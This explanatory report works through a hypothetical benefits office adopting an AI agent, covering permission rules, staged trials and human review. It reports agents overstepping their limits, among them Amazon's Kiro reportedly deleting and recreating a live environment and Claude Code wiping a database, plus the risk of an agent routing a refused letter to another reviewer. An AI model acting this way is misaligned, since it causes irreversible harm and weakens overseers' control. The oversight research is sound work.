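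Every model also asked the user less often when doing a task itself than when judging a proposed action. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of its judgements but only 4.2% of its attempts at the same tasks. Pochampally couldn't identify the cause because the two settings differed in several ways. For example, models doing the task weren't shown the proposed action or told about permission. The gap is another reason for the office not to test the agent by asking it questions.

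The models did choose to act less often when the proposed action was irreversible, by between 17 and 63 percentage points. Whether other people would see the result had almost no effect on their choices, which is worrying for an office where mistakes often consist of telling the wrong person something. These figures are rough, because each feature had only 12 pairs of scenarios, and 13 of the 24 pairs on stakes and reversibility also changed something else.

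People also disagree about when an agent should ask. The three computer science students who labelled the 156 scenarios were unanimous on only 79. If the office's caseworkers would disagree too, the agent has no settled practice to learn from, and someone has to choose a rule.

That choice involves a trade-off between overstepping and needless questions. Mittal and colleagues found that 7.5% of the failures in the Reddit reports were agents doing work outside the task, and 4.2% were agents taking consequential actions without asking. Only 1.2% were agents asking when they should have proceeded, so overstepping was reported nearly ten times as often as needless asking.

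The true ratio could be very different. People are probably more likely to post about an agent that deletes their work than about one that asks many tedious questions, and most of the large communities in the sample are for programmers. Mittal and colleagues collected the posts to find out what kinds of failure exist, and they say the posts can't show how common each kind is. When they surveyed 73 experienced users, the share who had encountered each kind of failure was unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit.

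The survey is more useful for judging how much each failure matters. On a five-point scale of seriousness, participants rated needless questions 1.93 on average, and they placed acting without permission among the failures that are both serious and hard to notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure, and all of them were users, who can often undo an agent's mistakes. An applicant who is wrongly refused might rate the failures differently. For actions that are hard to undo, the office should accept some needless questions, but not so many that they overwhelm the people who answer them.

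### Inherited access at Amazon

Permissions protect an institution only if someone has set them for the agent. In December 2025, a service that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their cloud spending went down in one region in mainland China. Amazon and the press disagree about the cause.

Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* relays a *Financial Times* report that engineers had allowed Amazon's coding agent Kiro to make certain changes, and that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The outage that followed lasted 13 hours. Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of their operator and gave them the same permissions. Such changes normally required a second person's approval, but these engineers hadn't needed it.

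Amazon blamed the interruption on "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It called the event extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. A spokesperson told The Stack that by default Kiro requests authorisation before acting, but the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. Amazon also denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* noted that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

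The two accounts differ over who was to blame, but they agree that the access was too broad. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have caused the same outage, but that doesn't show that a person would have. Companies often give experienced engineers more access than they need and rely on them not to use it, and an agent given the same access may not show the same restraint. The employees' account suggests that the two-person sign-off didn't apply to these changes, although Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* that Kiro "bypassed" it.

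Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to live systems, though The Stack observed that Amazon didn't specify who counted as a peer or whether the rule covered access by an agent. A year later, AWS previewed separate identities for individual agents, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*. An agent with its own identity can have fewer permissions than the person who starts it.

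In *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), Amazon's Kiro team also describes a more restrained use of an agent on live systems. The agent investigates alarms and writes a diagnosis, and an engineer decides what to do next. Because 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data, the team can put a check on the rest without slowing most of the work.

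The benefits office should therefore give the agent its own account. If the agent used a senior caseworker's login, it could close claims and change payments from the first day, even though nobody had decided to allow this.

Individual users shouldn't be able to relax the limits either, because a caseworker with 40 files waiting will be tempted to do so. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Code lets users specify which actions need their permission, but that some programmers prefer to let it take more actions without their approval, partly to save time. One engineer who let it both plan and carry out changes to a website lost the live database, which he later recovered with help from AWS support.

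### Sorting the benefits office's actions

The office can now assign a rule to each kind of action. The monthly numbers in the table are assumptions that add up to the agent's 100,000 actions.

| Action | Number a month | Stakes if it goes wrong | Can the office undo it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open documents and records for the current case | 60,000 | Low | Nothing changes | Act |
| Draft letters and summaries for a caseworker | 20,000 | High for summaries | Yes, until the caseworker decides | Act |
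| Add notes and update the file | 15,000 | Usually low | Yes, from an earlier version | Act |
| Send the applicant a standard acknowledgement or request for documents | 4,000 | Low | Nearly always, with a second message | Act |
| Ask an employer to confirm wages | 300 | High, because it reveals the claim | No | Ask first |
| Send a refusal or change a payment | 700 | High | Not fully | Ask first |
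| Write to a landlord or other third party, delete a record, close an application or change its own permissions | None | High | No, or only in part | Forbid |

Most of the permissions in the table depend on whether the action can be undone, including those for the 99,000 actions that the agent may take without asking. Summaries are harder to classify, because a caseworker who relies on a bad one may refuse a valid claim. The office still lets the agent write them, because a summary has no effect until a person acts on it, but the caseworker must have the original documents to hand.

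Whether an action is classed as "ask first" or "forbid" depends on whether the office needs the agent to take it. Writing to an employer or a landlord reveals that someone has claimed benefits, and the office can't undo that disclosure. The office sometimes has to confirm wages to decide a claim, so it lets the agent write to employers with permission. It has no comparable reason to let the agent contact landlords. If one arises, a caseworker can write the letter.

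Software should enforce the last three rows. The agent's account cannot delete records, close applications or change its own permissions, and its email program rejects unlisted addresses. For the 1,000 actions a month that need permission, the agent can prepare a letter or a payment change, but only a caseworker's account can release it. If the office only instructed the agent to ask, and the agent overlooked that instruction one time in 50, 20 of these actions would go ahead each month without anyone seeing them.

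The system should request permission with questions that a plain yes can answer. When Pochampally replied to his agents with a fixed approval, they went on to act after 117 of 120 simple permission questions, 65% of questions that offered an alternative, and a third of questions about timing. "May I send this refusal to this address?", with the letter attached, is a better request than "Should I refuse this claim or wait for more documents?", which leaves the decision to the caseworker and makes it unclear what a yes would approve.

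Actions that are easy to undo one at a time may be hard to undo in bulk. Staff can restore one wrong address in a minute, but 15,000 wrong entries would take weeks to repair, and letters would have gone to the wrong addresses in the meantime. The agent makes about 700 file updates on a normal working day, so the office could have the software stop it after 1,000 updates in a day and alert a supervisor. This would limit the damage from a sudden fault, but it would not help with the queue described in the first section, where incomplete applications wait until the 60-day rule closes them. Each change to the queue is minor and reversible, so sorting actions individually would not have revealed the problem either.

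## Introducing the system in stages and measuring its effects on people

A field trial could reveal the problem with the queue, but only if it runs long enough. A one-month pilot would end before the 60-day rule had closed any of the applications that the agent put at the bottom. Before the trial starts, the office should decide how long each stage will last, what to count and which results would halt the trial, because once it has results it may be inclined to defend them.

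### Four stages

Suppose the office has ten local branches, each with 500 applications a month, and draws lots to decide the order in which they get the agent. The durations and thresholds in the table are assumptions, and another office might reasonably choose different ones.

| Stage | What the office measures | What permits the next stage | What forces a step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running alongside staff, one month: the agent works on every new application, but nobody sees its output and its letters go nowhere | Attempts at forbidden actions, and differences from the caseworkers' own work in 300 cases | No forbidden attempts, and an explanation for every serious difference | A forbidden attempt returns the agent to testing |
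| Small pilot, three months: one branch uses the agent, and staff read every letter before it goes out | Errors, corrections, staff time, complaints | Staff correct fewer than 1% of letters and can still work when the agent is down | A disclosure to the wrong person, or a serious error that staff missed |
| Limited live use, six months: five branches use the agent and five wait | Wrong decisions, waiting times, applications closed by the 60-day rule, complaints | Applicants do no worse than in the waiting branches, including applicants with incomplete papers | Clear harm to any group of applicants returns the agent to one branch |
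| Full use: all ten branches use the agent | The same outcomes, plus caseworkers' results on some cases without the agent | Wider authority needs a separate decision | A crossed threshold or a new configuration returns the agent to an earlier stage |

In the first stage, software can count forbidden attempts across all 5,000 applications. If there are none, the rule of three puts the rate below 0.06%, or three applications a month. People have to judge the agent's summaries. *Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance* (Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci, 2026) describes a bank that ran each new lending model on 100 existing client files and had relationship managers compare its recommendations with their own. Where they differed, the bank investigated whether the model had picked up a real pattern or a quirk of the data. It approved the model only after the recommendations mostly matched and staff understood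 the remaining disagreements.

The agent's letters aren't sent at this stage, so it gets no replies, and the stage covers only the beginning of any case that needs another document. It also can't show what caseworkers would do with a summary.

The College of Policing's *Ongoing monitoring* advises police forces in England and Wales on stepping back. Forces should set thresholds that trigger human review and retesting, retest at regular intervals even if the system stays within them, and watch for upgrades by the supplier. They should also have contingency plans and know which other systems would be disrupted if they stopped the AI. An office could easily neglect these preparations. If it has moved half its caseworkers elsewhere by the time it needs to step back, too few people may remain to write the 20,000 drafts a month that the agent used to produce.

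### Why the office needs a comparison group

Waiting times can fall because of new staff, a quiet season or a change in the law, and an office that only compares "before" with "after" will credit all of this to the agent. Suppose that decisions in the five branches with the agent took 30 days on average before it arrived and 26 days afterwards. In the five waiting branches, the average fell from 34 days to 32 over the same period. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

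(26 − 30) − (32 − 34) = −2 days

An evaluator who looked only at the branches with the agent would estimate a saving of four days, and one who compared the two groups only at the end would estimate six. The calculation assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the agent. Choosing by lot which branches go first makes that more plausible, because the keenest or best-run branches don't all go first.

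A delayed start is also fairer than permanently denying some branches the system. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, grouped 55 classes by subject and level, then drew lots within each group to decide which would introduce AI immediately and which would wait one teaching term. Before the draw, every instructor submitted a plan for using AI and chose how to measure learning. This meant that both the immediate and the delayed classes had enthusiastic instructors, and that no instructor could choose a flattering measure later. An office with more branches could start two at a time every few months, which would also help it distinguish the agent's effect from seasonal changes.

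Ten branches are few for this comparison, because applications in the same branch share a manager and local habits and so provide less information than the same number of unrelated applications. If each branch handles 500 applications a month and the correlation is assumed to be 0.01, the correction for repeated measurements from the section on tests reduces the 2,500 monthly applications in each group to the equivalent of about 417 unrelated ones. If caseworkers normally get 10% of decisions wrong, the two groups would have to differ by about four percentage points before the office could rule out chance. More months of data would hardly help, because five branches with that correlation can never provide as much information as more than 500 unrelated applications. Data from before the start would help more, because they let the office subtract lasting differences between branches.

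The office could get more units by drawing lots among caseworkers instead. But the agent reorders a queue that everyone in a branch shares, so it would affect the comparison group too.

### What the tutor trials found

Three trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 had conflicting results. They measure effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely students' scores vary. A gain of about 0.26 SD moves a student from the 50th percentile to roughly the 60th.

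Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half of the classrooms to use Google's Gemini tutor in two of four weekly lessons for eight weeks. Teachers in both groups had the same training. In the tutor classrooms, they introduced each lesson, had students work with Gemini in pairs and then led a discussion. Scores on a test designed and run by an outside firm rose by 0.258 standard deviations (SD), with a 95% interval from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true gain could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. The researchers estimate that students who started one SD above average gained about 0.45 SD, while those who started one SD below gained about 0.06 SD. The AEA RCT Registry, where researchers register trials, lists 1,637 students at the end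 of the trial, so about 7% of those enrolled have no final result.

The trial in Tennessee ran for two school years in 18 middle schools. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, randomly chose grades within each school to use Khan Academy's practice software with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during existing remedial sessions. Mathematics scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about the gain expected from Khan Academy without the tutor, based on earlier research. While 96% of students wrote to the tutor at least once, the median student sent it nothing on two-thirds of practice days, and only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

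Sal Khan, who founded the organisation that supplies the tutor, prefers to "anchor on" a higher estimate from the trial, a gain of 0.14 SD (*What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*). That estimate is legitimate, but it is for a full year of active participation in the programme. The lower figures include everyone in the assigned grades who had entered remedial sessions, even those who later left because their scores had improved. A benefits office deciding whether to adopt an agent needs the equivalent of the lower figures, since some of its staff won't use the agent much either.

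Access to an AI tutor built into their courses seems to have harmed students at a large US public university. Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors there in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations (SD) and participation in the online course system by 0.90 SD. Across all courses, the fall in grades was 0.29 SD and less certain. The estimated losses were greater among students who were the first in their family to attend university.

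The gap between +0.26 and −0.37 can't serve as an estimate of how much the institution matters. The trials are consistent with AI tutors working when teachers lead and failing when students are left alone with them, but they also differ in the tutor, the students' ages, the subjects and the length of use. They compared the tutors with different alternatives, too. In Tennessee, 14 of the 18 schools used other practice software in at least some of the control sessions. The outcomes also differ, since a final grade measures something different from an outside test.

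Li and colleagues' study is a closer comparison with the university result because it also followed university students over full terms. Exam scores rose by 0.32 SD in the analysis of individual students and 0.26 SD in the analysis of whole classes, with no detectable change in participation. The researchers attribute the gains to the instructors, who designed the tools for their own classes and revised them in use. That is plausible, but they didn't test it directly, because no group in the trial used a centrally designed tool. The instructors had also volunteered, and most universities can't count on instructors doing so.

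A stronger test keeps the system the same and varies how people use it. At a Chilean university, Gallegos gave students guidance on using a course assistant to learn, and their final-exam results improved by 0.21 standard deviations. Encouragement alone may achieve less. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) describes two trials in which elementary school students had scheduled time for an AI reading platform. Nearly half of those working alone never opened it, and having a tutor in the room to keep them engaged added only one to four minutes of use a week.

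### An assistant in Kenyan clinics

In 2025, Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, tested AI Consult, an assistant that reads a patient's record as the clinician fills it in. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red alert that the clinician must acknowledge. The clinician still makes every decision. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report the results in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. OpenAI, whose model the assistant used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

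Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool. For the others, it ran silently and recorded the alerts they would have seen. The abstract gives a total of 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579. Physicians who didn't know which group a visit belonged to rated a random sample of 5,666 records. In the main period, from March to mid-April, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

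During the first month, when clinicians had the tool and some initial training, the reductions were only 6% and 4%, and either could have been due to chance. The alerts were generally good, but clinicians often left them unresolved. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, even though only one group could see the alerts. Penda then appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to coach the others, tracked how often each clinician left red alerts unresolved, and showed clinicians how they ranked among their peers. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those who couldn't see the alerts.

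Korom and colleagues take the stronger results as evidence for this active introduction. It probably helped, but Penda had also fixed a fault, missed in testing before launch, that made the alerts arrive too late. Nobody randomised the coaching, so the study can't separate its effect from the effects of the repair or practice. The uncertainty ranges for the two periods also overlap, and the reduction in test-ordering errors was slightly larger in the first month.

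It is unclear whether patients did better. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. That difference could be due to chance, and more than 60% of patients gave no answer. Visits with the tool also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. The same increase on each of the benefits office's 5,000 applications would add about 285 hours of staff time a month.

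Korom and colleagues judged that following the tool's alerts might have prevented two deaths, one in each group. In the silent group, a young adult with chest pain died after the tool raised several red alerts that the clinician couldn't see. In the other group, an infant with low oxygen died during the first month, when alerts were not reliably visible. An institution that runs a system silently needs to decide beforehand whether anyone will look at its most urgent warnings. The benefits office, for example, might show a supervisor only the cases in which the agent predicts that a family is about to lose its home.

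### How staff and records change

Staff adapt to a system in ways that a short pilot can miss. They may rely on it for work they used to do themselves, read less and less of its requests before approving them, or find ways to avoid using it as intended. Some Penda clinicians were used to writing up a visit afterwards, so a patient could have collected the medicine before the tool checked the prescription. Penda had to coach them to write their notes during the visit. Skumanich and Kim (2026), in *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution*, argue that such effects build up over repeated use and rarely show in evaluations before launch, but their paper offers a framework and no data.

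The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find them. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The study was observational and had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, so a busier schedule or a different mix of patients could also have lowered the rate. Still, a fall of six percentage points is large enough that any institution introducing a similar tool should check for a similar decline.

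Penda's clinicians appeared to learn to avoid common mistakes before the tool pointed them out. The share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the silent group. But Penda's clinicians still had their tool, whereas the Polish doctors were working without theirs. AI Consult also comments on what a clinician has already written, which may keep clinicians in practice better than a system that points to the answer first. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment with high school students that supports this idea. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams without it, and a version limited to tutoring avoided this harm.

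The benefits office can directly measure how well caseworkers decide cases without the agent's summary by having each of them decide a few cases a month that way and having a senior colleague mark the results. Branches still waiting for the agent should do the same, or the office won't know whether a decline has anything to do with the agent.

Records change as well. The agent's summary goes into the applicant's file, and when the applicant renews a claim a year later, the agent may read its old summary as evidence. Let e be the share of files that contain an error from an earlier summary. If a share s of these errors survives each renewal, and the agent adds an error to a share a of the remaining files, the share after the next renewal is

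e′ = se + a(1 − se)

Suppose the agent makes an error in 2% of files each year and 90% of old errors survive. The share of files with an error then rises from 2% towards about 17%, although the agent's own error rate stays the same. If caseworkers caught half of the old errors at each renewal, the share would level off at about 4%. The office can limit the build-up by labelling everything the agent writes and making it start each renewal from the original documents.

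Altered records can also distort an evaluation. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, and the physicians who rated their work saw only the records, so part of the measured improvement may be better note-taking. Ratings by two OpenAI models showed larger reductions in treatment errors than the physicians' ratings did. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be because a language model had shaped the notes. The benefits office will face a similar problem when it tests a new version of the agent on closed cases. Caseworkers will have decided those cases with the old version's summaries in front of them, so the new version's agreement with their decisions will be weaker evidence of its quality than it seems. It's worth setting aside a few hundred cases from before the agent arrived for these tests.

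### People who never chose the system

Staff and managers can report that a system is working well while the people they serve have a worse experience. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, reports on one of the first randomised trials of AI in teaching. Teachers saved time, but students found AI-assisted classes less interesting and less enjoyable, and felt less motivated to learn. A school that measured only teachers' hours would have missed these effects on students.

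Penda's patients could refuse to let researchers use their data, but they couldn't choose whether the tool was used in their care, because that depended on how clinicians were randomly assigned. Applicants to the benefits office similarly can't choose a branch without the agent. At a minimum, the office should measure what happens to applicants and report the results separately for those likely to fare worst, since the average could improve while people with incomplete papers wait longer.

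Complaints are one source, and the College of Policing advises forces to have a process for escalating complaints about AI from inside and outside the organisation. To turn complaints into a measurement, the office has to record the branch, the date and what went wrong for each one, then divide the number of complaints by the number of applications. It shouldn't rely on applicants to mention the agent, because many won't know it exists. Landlords, employers and relatives also need a way to complain, even though they have no case number.

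Suppose the five branches with the agent receive 40 complaints in a month and the five waiting branches receive 25, each group from 2,500 applications. Random variation could easily produce a gap of up to 16, so the office can't yet tell whether the agent caused the difference of 15. If the same rates continued for a second month, the totals would be 80 and 50, and the difference of 30 would exceed the 22 or so that chance would explain. Lasting differences between branches would make both results less certain. Staff should read the complaints without waiting for the totals, since one letter to the wrong landlord is enough to require a return to the previous stage.

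The number of complaints is not a reliable measure of how well the office treats people. More people will object if the agent's letters explain clearly how to do so, while people who are ill or afraid of losing their benefits may keep quiet. The office could telephone a random sample of applicants, as Penda did with its patients, but satisfaction also has limits as a measure. Penda's patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere when a physician judged that they had received an inappropriate medicine (7.9%) than when all their medicines were appropriate (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted. Similarly, an applicant whom the office overpays by mistake is unlikely to complain until it asks for the money back. The office therefore also has to check a random sample of decided cases, including those that nobody complained about.

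## Organising human review

The benefits office lets its agent take 99,000 actions a month without approval, and a caseworker has to release the other 1,000. This arrangement doesn't settle who reviews the 99,000 or when, or how much attention the 1,000 get. A caseworker who reads a refusal letter before it goes out can stop it, but may be reading the fortieth letter that day. A supervisor who reviews last month's files can take more time and compare cases, but can't stop letters that have already been sent.

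### Where people can stand

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, describe how 17 experienced developers oversaw agents that write software. In interviews in July and August 2025, the developers described four kinds of oversight work: setting limits before giving the agent a task, planning the task with it, monitoring it as it worked, and reviewing the result. Approving individual actions is a fifth possibility, and many agent products ask for it. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company as the researchers, so the study shows what people do but not how common it is. In the benefits office, the five places would look like this:

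| Place | What the person sees | What the person can still stop | What the person misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting limits beforehand | Typical cases, past mistakes, the agent's settings | Any action that software can recognise and block | Situations that nobody thought of |
| Planning with the agent | The steps the agent proposes for a case | The whole plan, before work starts | Departures from the plan, and facts that turn up later |
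| Approving each action | One letter or payment change | That letter or payment change | The combined effect of several actions, and errors that look routine |
| Watching and interrupting | Actions as the agent takes them | The rest of the task | Anything that is over before the person reacts |
| Checking afterwards | Finished cases, and patterns across them | Repeats of the mistake, and effects the office can still reverse | Rare mistakes outside the sample |

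Some of the developers spent a long time setting limits, for example listing things the agent must never delete, while others kept the default settings. Many put more effort into planning, where they split a task into small pieces that they could test separately. This made the results easier to review, but it also encouraged several developers to treat the agreed plan as a reliable account of what the agent had then done, which is risky. A caseworker who approves a plan to request one missing certificate should still check which letters the agent sent.

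Few of the developers watched their agents at work, and those who did mostly skimmed. Small tasks finished quickly, and correcting an agent halfway through often failed. One developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again. In a later survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. They may not have watched every step, though. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes people using a tool that displays each of an agent's steps. They looked up particular steps when they had a question instead of following the whole display.

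The benefits office couldn't watch everything the agent does, because it takes about ten actions a minute if it works only in office hours. Watching makes sense for the first few days after a configuration change, or for a handful of unusual cases.

Developers seem to want agents to seek approval sometimes, but not constantly. In the same survey, 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Of the 21 experienced users *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed, 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones. The office's rule for hard-to-undo actions follows the same idea, although developers' preferences are weak evidence of what protects an applicant.

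Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees discussed checking afterwards more than any other form of oversight. They took shortcuts here too, such as accepting code because it passed its tests, or trusting the agent in areas they didn't know. One had shipped a feature in a programming language that was new to them a month earlier. An office has no automatic test for whether a summary is fair to the applicant, so its reviewers have even less to rely on.

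A supervisor could check a random 300 of the 99,000 unreviewed actions each month, which would take 15 hours at three minutes each. If 1% of the actions contained a recognisable mistake, the sample would include at least one 95% of the time. If a fault affected only 20 actions a month, the sample would miss it 94% of the time. The supervisor should therefore add cases that are likely to go wrong, and should look at whole groups of cases as well as single actions. For example, a supervisor who listed every application closed under the 60-day rule would see at once that incomplete applications were expiring at the bottom of the queue, which no one would discover by approving letters.

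### What review costs and what it misses

Reviewing all 100,000 actions for 30 seconds each would take about 833 hours a month, the work of five or six full-time people. Half a minute is also too short to compare a summary with the documents behind it. Reviewing only the 1,000 hard-to-undo actions, at three minutes each, would take 50 hours, or about a third of one person's time.

Suppose 10 of those 1,000 actions are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80% of errors let two through each month, while reviewers who catch 40% let six through. Over a year, that adds up to 24 or 72 mistakes that the office can't fully undo, although the timesheets show 50 hours of review a month in both cases.

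Giving reviewers more time might help. If six minutes per action instead of three raised the catch rate from 40% to 80%, the office would spend another 50 hours a month on review and prevent four more mistakes, or one for every 12.5 extra hours. That seems worthwhile when a wrong refusal can make someone lose a flat.

The same 50 hours could instead go to a second reader. If each reader caught 40% of errors independently, the two would miss 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so three or four of the ten would get through. But two caseworkers who see the same summary tend to miss the same things, so the second reader helps most by starting from the original documents.

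### Approval fatigue and automation bias

In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, "approval fatigue" means that people who approve many requests stop paying close attention to them. Breaks and fewer requests help with this fatigue, but they may do little about automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Automation bias can affect even a well-rested caseworker on the first letter of the day. A better remedy for it is to have the caseworker record a decision before seeing the agent's.

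Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of permission requests, and suggests that manual review can become habitual. The approval rate alone can't show this, because most requests are probably harmless. In the benefits office, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of the 1,000 actions, and so would a careless one who approved nearly everything.

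Anthropic also ran an experiment that avoids this problem. Partway through a programming session, it replaced a routine permission request with a dangerous command. The software vendor Hyrax reports that only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) stopped it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it used the results to justify letting software approve actions by default. Paid testers may also have had less to lose than people working on their own systems. The decline still looks like fatigue, but fatigue can't explain why about 83% of testers didn't stop the command early in a session. They may not have recognised the danger, or may never have been reading closely.

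If the office's caseworkers did as badly, they would miss eight or nine of the ten wrong actions each month. The 1,000 approvals come to about 48 per working day, so a single reviewer would reach 50 requests in about a day. Sharing them among the ten branches would give each about five a day. That should reduce fatigue, but it won't help a caseworker who can't tell from the request that something is wrong.

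The content of requests therefore matters as much as their number. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files (some reports involved both). For the office, "Send letter 4471?" would be just as uninformative. A useful request shows the letter, the recipient and what it will reveal, next to the evidence for the decision.

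*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that requests also show whether the user could reverse the action. It raises the further problem of what a refusal means if the agent can find another way to do the same thing. When a caseworker rejects a letter, the office's software should return the case to that caseworker, so that the agent can't submit a reworded version to someone else.

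Giving people more to check in the same time can also cause problems. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the system's particular weaknesses and concentrating on borderline cases. The workshops recorded participants' opinions of these methods, and the methods they preferred may not catch the most errors.

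Boredom is harder to fix through design. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed a learning assistant's conversations with students. The tutors had to review only five conversations a week, but they found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. A filter that let them choose which conversations to read made the work more interesting. They remained unsure whether their feedback had any effect, even after the researchers used it once to revise the assistant's instructions. The benefits office could tell its caseworkers each month which of their corrections had led to a change. However, it should not let them choose the cases in the random sample, because they will skip dull cases, which can also contain mistakes.

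### Does experience make people better overseers?

If approval works this badly, an institution might prefer experienced people who let the agent work and step in when necessary. Anthropic's February 2026 measurements suggest that its users adopt this approach as they gain experience. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns (stretches of the agent's work) among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. For agents that Anthropic's customers had built, a person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

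Experienced users approve less and interrupt more, from which Anthropic concludes that they still follow what the agent does and haven't given up oversight. This is a reasonable reading, but the data allow other explanations. They come from one provider, cover late 2025 and early 2026, and in Claude Code consist overwhelmingly of software work. Claude itself classified the tasks' complexity and the human involvement, and it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the 87% and 67% figures for human involvement are upper limits. The automatic approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions did so within a few months. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start.

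Users don't always interrupt an agent because they have caught an error. In 32% of interruptions, they were correcting the agent or giving it missing technical information. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The number of interventions also depends on how good the agent is. Among Anthropic staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

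Newer data from outside Anthropic are less reassuring. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real programming sessions, found interruption rates of 3.5% to 5.2% that were stable over time. Users also corrected the agent after roughly 46% of prompts, whether they shared the programming with it or left it all to the agent. Yet the code contained 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote all of it and 0.15 when people and agents worked together. Differences in the projects or users, rather than the way of working, may explain the gap. Even so, people can evidently correct an agent often and still let serious faults through.

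Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, are much more pessimistic about experience. They start from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less its operator practises and the less the operator knows about the current situation, so the operator is least prepared in the rare case that needs a person. They think agents make this worse by producing more material than anyone can read. People then fall back on shortcuts and come to accept a fluent explanation as a correct one. If the provider trains its system on their approvals, the system may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve.

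The last step is a hypothesis, and the position paper draws much of its evidence from other uses of AI and from older kinds of automation. The fall in detection among Polish endoscopists fits the argument about skill but doesn't test whether it holds for agents. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorise. This is a reason why adapting might be harder, but it doesn't show that people fail to adapt.

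The closest evidence comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), which followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agent-written code. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell over the period, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. The typical size of the agents' changes stayed the same, which makes it less likely that the work got easier. But the agents' code may have improved, and reviewers may have learned which changes were safe. Approval rates don't show how many faulty changes they let through.

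Both sides agree that having people approve every action works badly. They disagree about whether people who have stopped approving every action will still notice a serious error. Anthropic's experiment with the dangerous command doesn't settle this, because it tested people who were approving requests, and a decline within one session is weak evidence about lasting changes in ability.

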